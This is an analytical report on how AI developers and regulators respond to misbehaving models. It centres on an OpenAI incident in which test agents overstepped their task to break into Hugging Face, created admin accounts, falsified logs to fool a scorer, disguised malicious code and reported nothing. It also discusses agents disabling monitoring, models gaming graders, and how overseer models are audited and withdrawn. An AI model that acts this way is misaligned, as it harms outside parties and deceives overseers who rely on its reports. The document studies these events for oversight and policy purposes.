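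OpenAI had programs that monitored models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with the incident in mind.

### What OpenAI shut off

OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs soon after the 19 July alert and blocked the test entirely the next day. It also cut its research sandboxes off from outside networks and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

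Withdrawing the model took longer. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model OpenAI never intended to release. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work using that model's family and locked away the weights. Two days later, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. The last known shutdown came on 29 July, ten days after the alert, when OpenAI found one more version still running.

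OpenAI encrypted the research model and barred its own researchers from using it. In its August reports, OpenAI described changes to how it trains later models but did not say whether it would retrain this one or use it again.

The other 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling and continued to sell. OpenAI argued that customers use the model with safeguards that were missing from the test. When OpenAI added the usual product instructions and software, the model's tendency to attack outside systems in ExploitGym fell more than 100-fold in some tests. Keeping the model on sale was defensible if that figure is right, but the figure came from OpenAI's own preliminary experiments, and the outside inquiry did not cover safeguards.

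The research model was the easier one to withdraw because only a few OpenAI employees used it, so the incident is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would withdraw a model that customers depend on. But OpenAI did accept substantial disruption elsewhere. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

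### Who decided

OpenAI's account of its response does not identify who ordered the research model's shutdown or who approved restarting the tests on 7 July. It describes teams from across the company that reported to executive leadership. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, oversaw the review and received regular briefings, but OpenAI does not say the committee made either decision.

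OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that the existing rules were unclear. For the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule had covered the alert of 27 June, the test would probably have stopped, because staff had confirmed that the activity was real.

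### What METR could and could not check

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They received a copy of the message board and about 1,300 agent transcripts with the full written reasoning, and they spoke at length with nine OpenAI researchers.

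This was much more than outsiders usually see, but OpenAI controlled the limits:

- It chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first warnings in May and the break-in on its own network on 19 July.
- The two sides agreed on seven questions. None covered OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident, or how training had produced the behaviour.
- The investigators could not question the research model or search OpenAI's systems themselves.
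- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They could describe the terms of the inquiry and state whether they thought OpenAI had removed anything important without saying so.

Wijk and colleagues reported no such removal. They admitted considering whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and said this influenced some of their drafting decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the terms and called for the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have, required by law if necessary.

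The investigators at first had about 285 transcripts, which covered only about 30% of the agents' activity on the message board. After they wrote in their draft that they might be missing important events, OpenAI invited them back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, including some they already had. The larger set covered more than 90% of the activity and showed that agents had falsified some of the logs.

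Falsified entries appeared in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. Agents had found a way to make a log show one command and its result when something else had happened. Investigators found only small, obvious tests of this method, but they could not rule out subtler cases. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. It may have meant different attempts, but the two accounts are hard to reconcile. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before both came out on 26 August, so they could not address the difference.

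The investigators also had more text than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They caught the model making mistakes and adopting the agents' point of view, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. The main counts are probably sound, because the messages and transcripts support them in several ways. Conclusions about how rarely the agents tried to deceive people are weaker, because they depend more on the model's judgement.

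### Deception, rule-breaking or both

The agents broke the rules. Their instructions allowed only one way to get the flag, and many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned that the user had authorised an attack on the test's target, "not HF infra". A few refused to take part, but more than 90% of the agents active on the message board at the height of the attack joined in.

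They also tried to deceive. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with their logs, and the ones that explained why were trying to get the scorer to treat the flag as legitimately found. People at OpenAI rely on the scorer to learn what the company's models can do, so a faked pass would have misled them. The agents knew the truth and would have had no reason to fake anything unless they expected a check. This meets the definition of deception used earlier for the coding agent, except that nobody found a case where the plan worked.

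Some agents misled Hugging Face. One submitted malicious code labeled as temporary network diagnostics, apparently to make it look harmless.

The evidence that agents set out to deceive OpenAI's staff is much weaker. Investigators found only rare and faint signs of agents reasoning about how to avoid human attention. But no agent reported the attack, and at most six considered alerting a person. One noticed exposed credentials and considered reporting them, but decided that this was not its task.

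The model's behavior is therefore best described as large-scale rule-breaking combined with attempts to deceive an automated check. This does not prove that the model was scheming against OpenAI, and OpenAI shut it down without such proof.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI accused the researchers of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain what the researchers had disclosed.

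The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests ahead of safety. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, but that he had received no further details and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

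Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right. A company has good reason to protect secrets even from an investigator it has invited, and Korbak may have crossed a line that he does not describe. But METR could not search OpenAI's systems itself, so its inquiry depended on researchers who were willing to talk. Employees who do not know what they may tell an investigator are safest saying little. The three researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated about their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI could reduce that risk without revealing secrets by publishing its rules for staff who deal with outside investigators and letting someone independent review the dismissals.

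### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI after the attack and sued it on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes two main claims. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety and security, and that by knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards it became a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that endangers the public at large. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

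OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards, and said it would keep working with Bonta's office. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gives the first point some support, since METR had recorded dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. But the problem being common is a weak defence if OpenAI knew its own tests were unsafe.

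Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The warnings of May and June partly support him because they showed that agents could escape their sandboxes, but OpenAI may not have expected hundreds of agents to attack another company together.

Bonta also cites OpenAI's own disclosures. In early October the company reported that agents working inside it had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. As in Entrust's case, the company's reports became evidence against it. A legal duty to report would weaken the incentive to keep quiet, because companies could then be penalized for not reporting.

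### Compared with a certificate authority's incident report

OpenAI's response compares with the rules for a CA's incident report as follows:

| | Certificate authority | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First disclosure | Within 72 hours | Two days after the alert of 19 July |
| Full report | Within 14 days | 38 days after that alert |
| Who can ask questions | Anyone, in a public tracker | METR and Redwood, on seven agreed questions |
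| Who decides when the matter is closed | The root program | OpenAI, apart from any court case |

OpenAI did well on the first measure. Within a day of the alert, it told Hugging Face what it had found, and it told the public a day later, whereas DigiNotar had kept quiet for six weeks. OpenAI may have had little choice, because Hugging Face's own investigation had already found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI's full report was late by a CA's standards but much more detailed than most incident reports. A 14-day limit might have produced a misleading report, because two weeks after the alert Wijk and colleagues were still working from less than a third of the agents' activity.

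The larger difference is that nobody outside OpenAI could insist on an answer. In Symantec's case, Ryan Sleevi of Google got Mozilla to reopen an issue by posting details from Symantec's own documents. A reader who notices that OpenAI and METR disagree about falsified logs has no comparable place to raise the discrepancy. In late July METR proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's findings. That would help, but a company that chooses its investigators and their questions would still have more control over the investigation than a CA does.

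A public tracker might also have helped before the attack. On 5 July OpenAI found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal server, and it privately told the server software's maker about the flaw. A CA that lost control of a system this way would have owed the public a first report by 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Some OpenAI staff had known about the message board since May, but the leaders handling the outage had not. A public report open to questions from anyone would have given those staff an obvious place to mention it.

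## What happens when an auditor or an AI overseer loses trust

An audit report gives a root program the auditor's verdict but shows little of the work behind it. A developer is in much the same position when an AI overseer approves another model's code. When Mozilla sanctioned WoSign for deception in October 2016, it also banned WoSign's unreliable auditor, the Hong Kong office of Ernst & Young (EY).

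### Why Mozilla banned one office

In the evidence document proposing the ban, Mozilla based it on two of the auditor's more ordinary oversights, not on its failure to notice backdated certificates. In April 2015, Google had found that most or all of WoSign's certificates had a wrong or missing policy identifier, a code for the rules under which a CA issues a certificate. Some also carried an advertisement in a field reserved for verified facts about the customer. Google thought a competent auditor should have caught many of these faults.

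The other oversight became known in 2016, when WoSign published a screenshot in one of its incident reports. The screenshot appeared to show a network program almost five years old, although the rules required CAs to install recommended security patches within six months. Mozilla expected an auditor to notice that too.

These faults were a fair basis for a ban because the auditor could have found them without WoSign's help. A careful auditor might miss a well-hidden scheme but would notice a fault that appeared in most of the certificates. Mozilla also held that a CA must disclose problems to its auditor. WoSign had disclosed some, including 1,132 SHA-1 certificates that were valid for longer than recommended. But its audit did not mention the flaw that let customers add other people's addresses to an order. WoSign's chief executive, Richard Wang, called that flaw too technical for most auditors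 to find.

The ban was permanent and covered the Hong Kong office's work anywhere in the world, but it did not apply to other EY offices. In the discussion of Wilson's draft plan, Gervase Markham said Mozilla might go further if it found problems with EY's audits elsewhere. Limiting the ban to one office made sense because Mozilla's *CA/Auditor Compliance* explains that the quality of an audit depends heavily on the individuals and the local office.

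The office seems to have had less chance to respond than WoSign did. Mozilla's usual procedure let an auditor that had made serious mistakes explain how it would avoid repeating them, and the auditor risked its standing only if the explanation failed to reassure Mozilla. More than two weeks after Mozilla proposed the ban, a participant asked Mozilla to make sure the office and EY's parent organisation knew about it. Markham replied that he would try to work out whom to tell.

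### What happened to another CA's audit

The ban also affected CNNIC, the Chinese CA whose new certificates Mozilla had stopped trusting in 2015. CNNIC needed a satisfactory audit to regain that trust, and it had just obtained one from EY Hong Kong, covering November 2015 to February 2016. A reader of Mozilla's tracker argued that Mozilla should reject the audit.

Markham suggested letting CNNIC's application proceed, since a different auditor would probably finish the next annual audit before Mozilla reached a decision. Mozilla chose a stricter course, and Wilson wrote in *CNNIC Action Items* that another EY office would have to check the existing audit and issue a revised opinion. She later closed the ticket because CNNIC had completed its own tasks, although Mozilla was still waiting for a statement from an auditor other than EY Hong Kong.

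This was a reasonable compromise, because CNNIC could avoid starting again without Mozilla having to rely on the banned office. But a second EY office had a reason to protect the firm's reputation, and Mozilla's plan of October 2016 included no general review of the banned office's other clients. CNNIC's audit was reviewed again while CNNIC was applying for readmission and Mozilla was already examining its paperwork.

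### The auditors of Symantec's partners

In February 2017, Symantec itself stopped accepting audits from two more EY offices, in Korea and Brazil, which had audited companies that issued certificates in Symantec's name. EY Korea's client was CrossCert, which had issued improper test certificates. According to Symantec (2017), EY Korea first said that CrossCert had not disclosed all the intermediates it used, then said that CrossCert had listed them all but that the list had been cut to a sample to save money. *Symantec Response T* (Medin, 2017) adds that EY Korea's report did not mention this limit. EY Brazil gave two different periods for the same audit, used outdated criteria and was slow to respond to Symantec.

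A better audit might still have missed the test certificates. CrossCert issued all 127 of them before June 2012 or after June 2016, and EY Korea's latest audit covered the year to June 2016. But that does not excuse EY Korea for failing to report that it had narrowed the audit.

Symantec and its own auditor, KPMG, were also overseers above EY Korea. Symantec read the partners' audit reports, and KPMG checked whether Symantec had received them and acted on any problems. Symantec admitted in *Questions for Symantec* that neither company had noticed that some required audits were missing. This mattered because Symantec supervised its partners almost entirely through audits. An AI developer could create the same weakness by having one model grade an agent's work and another model read only the grades.

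Mozilla later opened public tickets about auditors as well as CAs. One, *Ernst & Young (Hanyoung) Korea*, tracked concerns about the audits of CrossCert and of a Korean government CA. Another, *Ernst & Young New York*, concerned the office's clean 2018 audits of Comodo, which had several known problems at the time. Auditors do not have to reply to such tickets, and Mozilla closed both without recording a sanction in them. Its list of refused auditors still contains only EY Hong Kong. Markham's condition for considering a wider ban had arguably been met, but banning the whole firm would have forced many CAs to change auditors at once.

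### AI models that oversee other models

AI developers use models as overseers because agents produce far more text than people can read. A monitor watches an agent's actions or written reasoning and alerts staff to problems. OpenAI has such monitors, though it had not run them on the agents that broke into Hugging Face. A grader scores a model's answers, and developers can use the scores to train the model. An approver decides whether work, such as a code change, may go ahead.

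Google's October 2026 report, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, found that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it to do so. The report also found that, in rare cases during training, the model tried to game its grading. The monitoring result is encouraging, but a model may behave differently when it does not suspect a test. The attempts to game grading give people a good reason to check some automatic grades by hand.

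An AI grader can also be biased without deceiving anyone. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) compared AI judges with human ones. GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than people did, and Claude v1 gave its own a 25% higher rate. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the study had too little data to establish a general bias.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found stronger evidence in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They trained models to recognise their own writing, and the better a model became at this, the more it preferred its own writing. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that judges also favoured models trained on text from the judge or a closely related model. These studies used older models, so the size of the bias may have changed. A developer should still measure it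 before letting a model grade others from the same family.

### What has to be rechecked

If a company discovers that its AI overseer has knowingly approved unsafe changes by coding agents, it has to recheck the overseer's approvals back to the last date when independent evidence showed that the overseer was sound. Such evidence could come from a review in which engineers judged a sample of changes without seeing the overseer's verdicts. If no such evidence exists, the company has to go back to the overseer's first day. It can't safely stop at the last software update, because the previous version may have had the same fault.

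The company also needs to know which approvals came from the overseer. Mozilla could not have blocked CrossCert's certificates as a group because nothing in them distinguished them from Symantec's own. Markham (2017), in *Symantec*, proposed issuing each partner's certificates from a separate intermediate bearing the partner's name. An AI developer can similarly record the overseer's exact version with every approval. This takes little effort at the time, and the information may be impossible to reconstruct later.

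When Symantec rechecked its partners' work, it treated only CrossCert's certificates as new requests and relied on the other partners' own records for the rest. The company with the AI overseer should treat every suspect approval as a new request, because a deceptive overseer may have written false reasons for its approvals. Symantec left most of the certificates working during the recheck. Ryan Sleevi of Google asked which rule allowed that, given the short deadlines for revoking misissued certificates. The AI overseer's company would face a similar choice about the changes the overseer approved, and could suspend the most dangerous ones while leaving the rest in use.

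Repairing an overseer does not correct its past decisions. Auditors found that Certsuperior, another Symantec partner, had poorly trained staff issuing certificates over an insecure network. Mozilla records that Symantec had the faults fixed under a 90-day plan, but that nobody checked the certificates issued while the faults existed until Symantec decided to close the partner programme. Markham proposed requiring such checks whenever an audit cast doubt on how a CA verified website addresses. He conceded that the checks would not fully address the risk from an insecure network, since an intruder could have done anything there.

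A review should start with the incidents the overseer closed, because the harm may be continuing. Those it closed wrongly may also be hard to spot. Medin explained that most of Symantec's automatic warnings were false alarms that staff cleared after a manual check. A wrongly cleared warning would have looked like routine work.

An overseer's grades are harder to undo than its approvals. The developer can reverse a bad code change that the overseer approved, but if it has trained another model on bad grades, their effects are spread through that model's weights. Google's small training run with a misapplied penalty showed that a scoring error can teach a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts. The developer should list every model trained on the overseer's grades and any later models built from those. The safest remedy is to retrain from a copy saved before the suspect grades were used. If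 that costs too much, the developer can retest the model from scratch with graders that have no connection to the old overseer.

### How much a sample can show

If a person needs 20 minutes to recheck one approval, 200,000 would take about 67,000 hours, or 37 years of full-time work. A random sample is much cheaper. Suppose reviewers check 3,000 approvals and find nothing wrong. If a share *p* of all approvals were bad, the probability of drawing 3,000 good ones would be about:

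(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. After 1,000 hours of work, the company can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 200 of the 200,000 approvals are bad. If the reviewers found six bad approvals instead, the best estimate would be 400 in total, with a 95% range of roughly 150 to 870.

When a sample contains no faults, dividing three by its size gives a rough upper limit on the error rate, which is 1% for a sample of 300. EY Korea's latest sample contained only 25 certificates. Even if the office drew them at random and found no faults, the result would rule out only error rates above about 11%.

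These limits assume that reviewers recognise every bad approval they see. If they miss a fifth, the limit for a clean sample of 3,000 rises from 200 bad approvals to about 250.

Random sampling works well for careless errors, which are usually numerous. It works badly if the overseer let through only a few changes that it had reason to choose:

| Bad approvals among 200,000 | Chance that a sample of 3,000 includes one or more | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
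|---|---|---|
| 200 | 95% | 3,000 |
| 10 | 14% | 52,000 |
| 1 | 1.5% | 190,000 |

Ten bad approvals would be an error rate of 0.005%, but any one of them could be serious. The company should check every approval that could do great damage, such as changes to access rights, security software or the training of other models, and sample the rest at random. Checking 5,000 high-risk approvals, for example, would add about 1,700 hours. The random sample could still miss a harmful change that looked unimportant, so the company should widen the search if it learns what the overseer was trying to achieve.

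### What could replace the overseer

To replace the AI overseer with human reviewers, the company would need about 37 people to handle 200,000 approvals a year at 20 minutes each. It would also have to find and train them, as Symantec did when it needed Korean speakers to finish rechecking CrossCert's certificates. Reviewers who are struggling to keep up may start approving changes without reading them closely. It is probably best to have people review only the high-risk changes, and to hold back or limit the rest until another overseer is ready.

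A model from another developer could take over much faster. The company would have to pay for it and might have to show confidential code to a competitor. The new model may also share some of the old one's blind spots if both were trained on similar data. Before relying on it, the company should test it on changes that people have already judged, including some that the old overseer wrongly approved. A newer version of the old overseer would be easier to install, but it would not be an independent replacement, just as another EY office would not be an independent replacement for CNNIC's auditor.

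Using several overseers reduces the dependence on any one of them. Suppose three models each miss 10% of bad changes and wrongly reject 2% of good ones. If their errors are independent, the results depend on how many must approve:

| Rule | Bad changes that pass | Good changes rejected, out of 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer decides | 10% | 4,000 |
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 11,800 |
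| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 240 |

Requiring all three to approve a change is the safest rule, but it roughly triples the computation and leaves people to deal with thousands of wrongly rejected changes. A majority vote spares people most of that work but lets through 28 times as many bad changes.

The benefit shrinks quickly if the models make the same mistakes. If all three miss the same 5% of bad changes, at least 5% will pass under any of these rules. The company should therefore choose models from different developers and have each examine the change before seeing the others' verdicts.

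## How widely used AI models are taken out of service, and who can appeal

Withdrawing a popular model disrupts many people who had no say in the decision, whereas replacing an AI overseer mainly affects the company that uses it. No developer or government is known to have withdrawn a widely used model for scheming. In the closest cases, OpenAI retired GPT-4o because it had newer models, and the US government cut off Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in a dispute over contract terms. The European Union has been able to require a developer to take a model off the market only since August 2026.

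### GPT-4o's two removals

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model for more than a year. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT without warning on the day it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. So many paying customers asked for it back that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) adds that only paying subscribers got it back, and that some users had become attached to its people-pleasing style.

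The second removal was more orderly, with 15 days' notice. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It had since made its newer models warmer and easier to customise. It wanted to concentrate on the models most people used, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

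The figure of 0.1% makes the group of users who chose GPT-4o sound smaller than it was. *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model From ChatGPT Consumer App* estimates the group at about 800,000 people, assuming ChatGPT had 800 million users. Most of those users didn't pay, so they could not have chosen GPT-4o. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice.

At that time, GPT-4o also remained available through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use its models. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* offers large organisations and universities some older models for a limited period while they adapt. Continued access is sensible in an ordinary retirement, but a developer withdrawing a deceptive model would have to close all these routes.

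The user protests of August 2025 worked as a very fast appeal, although no rule gave users a right to one. They were a good reason to restore the model because OpenAI had removed it only because it had a newer one. If OpenAI had removed it for deceiving people, the protests should have counted for little, since users can't easily tell whether a model they like is honest. Flattering people may even win a model more defenders.

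### Why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and it refused.

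That afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. The formal decisions followed on 3 March under two laws, a procurement statute known as section 3252 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

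The government gave its reasons in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He objected to the company's contract terms and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic's chief executive had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

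The government said it could not trust Anthropic, but it did not accuse Claude of deceiving anyone, and it later backed away from its main technical argument. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a Claude model once the Pentagon has installed it. Anthropic also cannot see what the Pentagon asks the model. Anthropic would have to train a new model to change Claude's behaviour, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test that model before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot fully inspect.

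### What agencies and contractors had to replace

Many civilian agencies cut off Claude within days, although the president's order was their only reason for doing so:

| Agency | What it did |
|---|---|
| General Services Administration | Suspended Anthropic's models on a shared government AI platform on 27 February |
| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access on 27 February |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused a request to authorise Claude on 28 February |
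| Treasury | Announced on 2 March that it was ending all use, and removed the models by the end of the week |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | Suspended access on 3 March |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | Told teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models |

The health department announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". It would have been better to identify these before the announcement. In 2011, the Dutch government similarly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar without a list of the public bodies that used its certificates.

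Contractors received conflicting instructions. Hegseth's announcement barred any company that did business with the military from all commercial activity with Anthropic, even unrelated work. The section 3252 designation excluded Anthropic only from contracts involving national security systems. A few days later, a Pentagon memo gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems and applied the ban to every defence contract.

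The Pentagon needed slightly longer than that. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that it had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models and would finish by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the replacements included newer OpenAI models and xAI's Grok. Michael said that military users preferred them, though he had also written the case for removing Claude. He conceded that, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model.

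Anthropic argued that the government was contradicting itself by calling Claude a security risk while requiring the company to supply it for up to six more months. That criticism is fair if the danger was sabotage of the installed model, but keeping that model for a while makes more sense if the danger was in future versions. Browser makers do much the same when they set a cutoff date for a certificate authority, rejecting certificates issued after that date but still accepting earlier ones.

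### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two places because the two laws have different routes to court. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled on section 3252 and the wider bans. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, can review a decision under the 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news blog's detailed account of the second ruling, makes it possible to compare them:

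| Question | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What is a supply chain risk? | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a system | Any person might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive |
| Did Anthropic have a right to respond first? | Yes, because the government had shown no urgency | No, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its views? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
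| Who won? | Anthropic, on nearly all its claims | The Pentagon, by two votes to one |

Lin permanently blocked the measures before her. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In response to Anthropic's argument about installed models, the majority noted that the Pentagon needs new versions and that Anthropic shapes each one through training. Judge Gregory Katsas called the Pentagon's fear of such changes reasonable, in a passage quoted in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

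The majority's point about new versions is serious, because tests can miss behaviour that a developer has deliberately hidden. But this is also true of models from the companies that replaced Anthropic. The Pentagon could reply that a company that refuses a use on principle has a motive to train its next model to refuse it too. That motive is a good reason to buy from another company, but a weaker reason to label Anthropic a security risk, since it had stated its limits openly.

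Judge Karen Henderson made a similar argument in her dissent, reading the 2018 law as covering intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, not the honest enforcement of contract terms. CCIA, a technology trade group, had supported Anthropic in the case. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticises the ruling for leaving contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

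Both laws were written to deal with people who tamper with a product, so neither fits a scheming model very well, and it is unclear whether they would cover one that deceived its users without its developer's knowledge. The Pentagon could stop using such a model without either law, but it might need one to make its contractors stop.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary although Congress's own words pointed to a narrower meaning. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.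 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because the full court has reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018.

The Pentagon's exclusion under the 2018 law has stayed in force. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it. The court described the harm to Anthropic as "relatively contained", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. By the time the court ruled in September, the Pentagon had moved nearly all its classified work to other models. A win for Anthropic would therefore have come too late to prevent most of the disruption, though it could still have reopened future contracts.

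### What the European Union can order

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, as Claude and the GPT models can. National authorities enforce most of the Act, but Orrick (2024), a law firm, explains that the European Commission alone enforces these rules, through its AI Office. Suppose that outside experts find signs that a widely used model hides its actions from the people overseeing it. The case could proceed as follows:

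1. Under Article 90, the scientific panel, a group of independent experts, sends the AI Office an alert with its reasons. It must have grounds to suspect a concrete risk at EU level.
2. Under Article 91, the Commission requests documents from the developer, including records of its safety tests.
3. Under Article 92, the AI Office evaluates the model or appoints experts to do it. It can demand access through an API or to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*
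4. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the developer to comply with its duties, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can also act without an alert, and can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it evaluates the model or requests measures. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise legally binding. This would help in cases like Entrust's, where Mozilla's only way to enforce the promises Entrust made in 2020 was to remove Entrust.

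The Act is less specific about how much evidence is needed. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal has no such condition, only the general one that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission would still have to show that a withdrawal was proportionate, as EU law requires of all its measures.

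Deception could plausibly justify these steps. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, lists loss of control as one of the large-scale risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. If a model hid its actions from its overseers, that would be evidence of this risk.

Developers have much stronger rights under the Act than any certificate authority had against a browser maker. Article 94 gives them the procedural rights in Article 18 of an earlier regulation on product safety checks (Springlex, 2024). The Commission must state its exact grounds, explain how to appeal and normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency, it can act first and hear the developer as soon as possible afterwards. The developer can ask the EU's courts to annul a binding decision, and the judges can cancel, reduce or increase a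 fine. An appeal does not suspend the decision unless a judge agrees.

General-purpose models have had to meet the Act's requirements since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them, including through fines, since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. As of early December 2026, there is no public record of the Commission requiring anyone to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so it is unclear how long the process would take.

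### California and New York

Two American states have laws on the most capable AI models, but neither law lets an official order a model off the market. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety plans and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. An earlier version of the act would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state dropped this rule before the law took effect.

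SB 53 explicitly requires a developer to report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. This gives California a way to learn about a deceptive model, although the state relies on the developer to report it. The developer would still decide whether to withdraw the model, unless a court intervened under another law. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the July break-ins may test how far a court will intervene.

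### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

Under the EU AI Act, withdrawing a product stops its further supply, while recalling it means getting back or disabling the copies people already have. A developer that runs a model only on its own servers can do both by switching it off.

If the developer has published the model's weights, it cannot shut the model down everywhere, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running it. Browsers regularly fetch updated lists of what to reject, but a downloaded model has no such list, and its user can replace any software that adds one.

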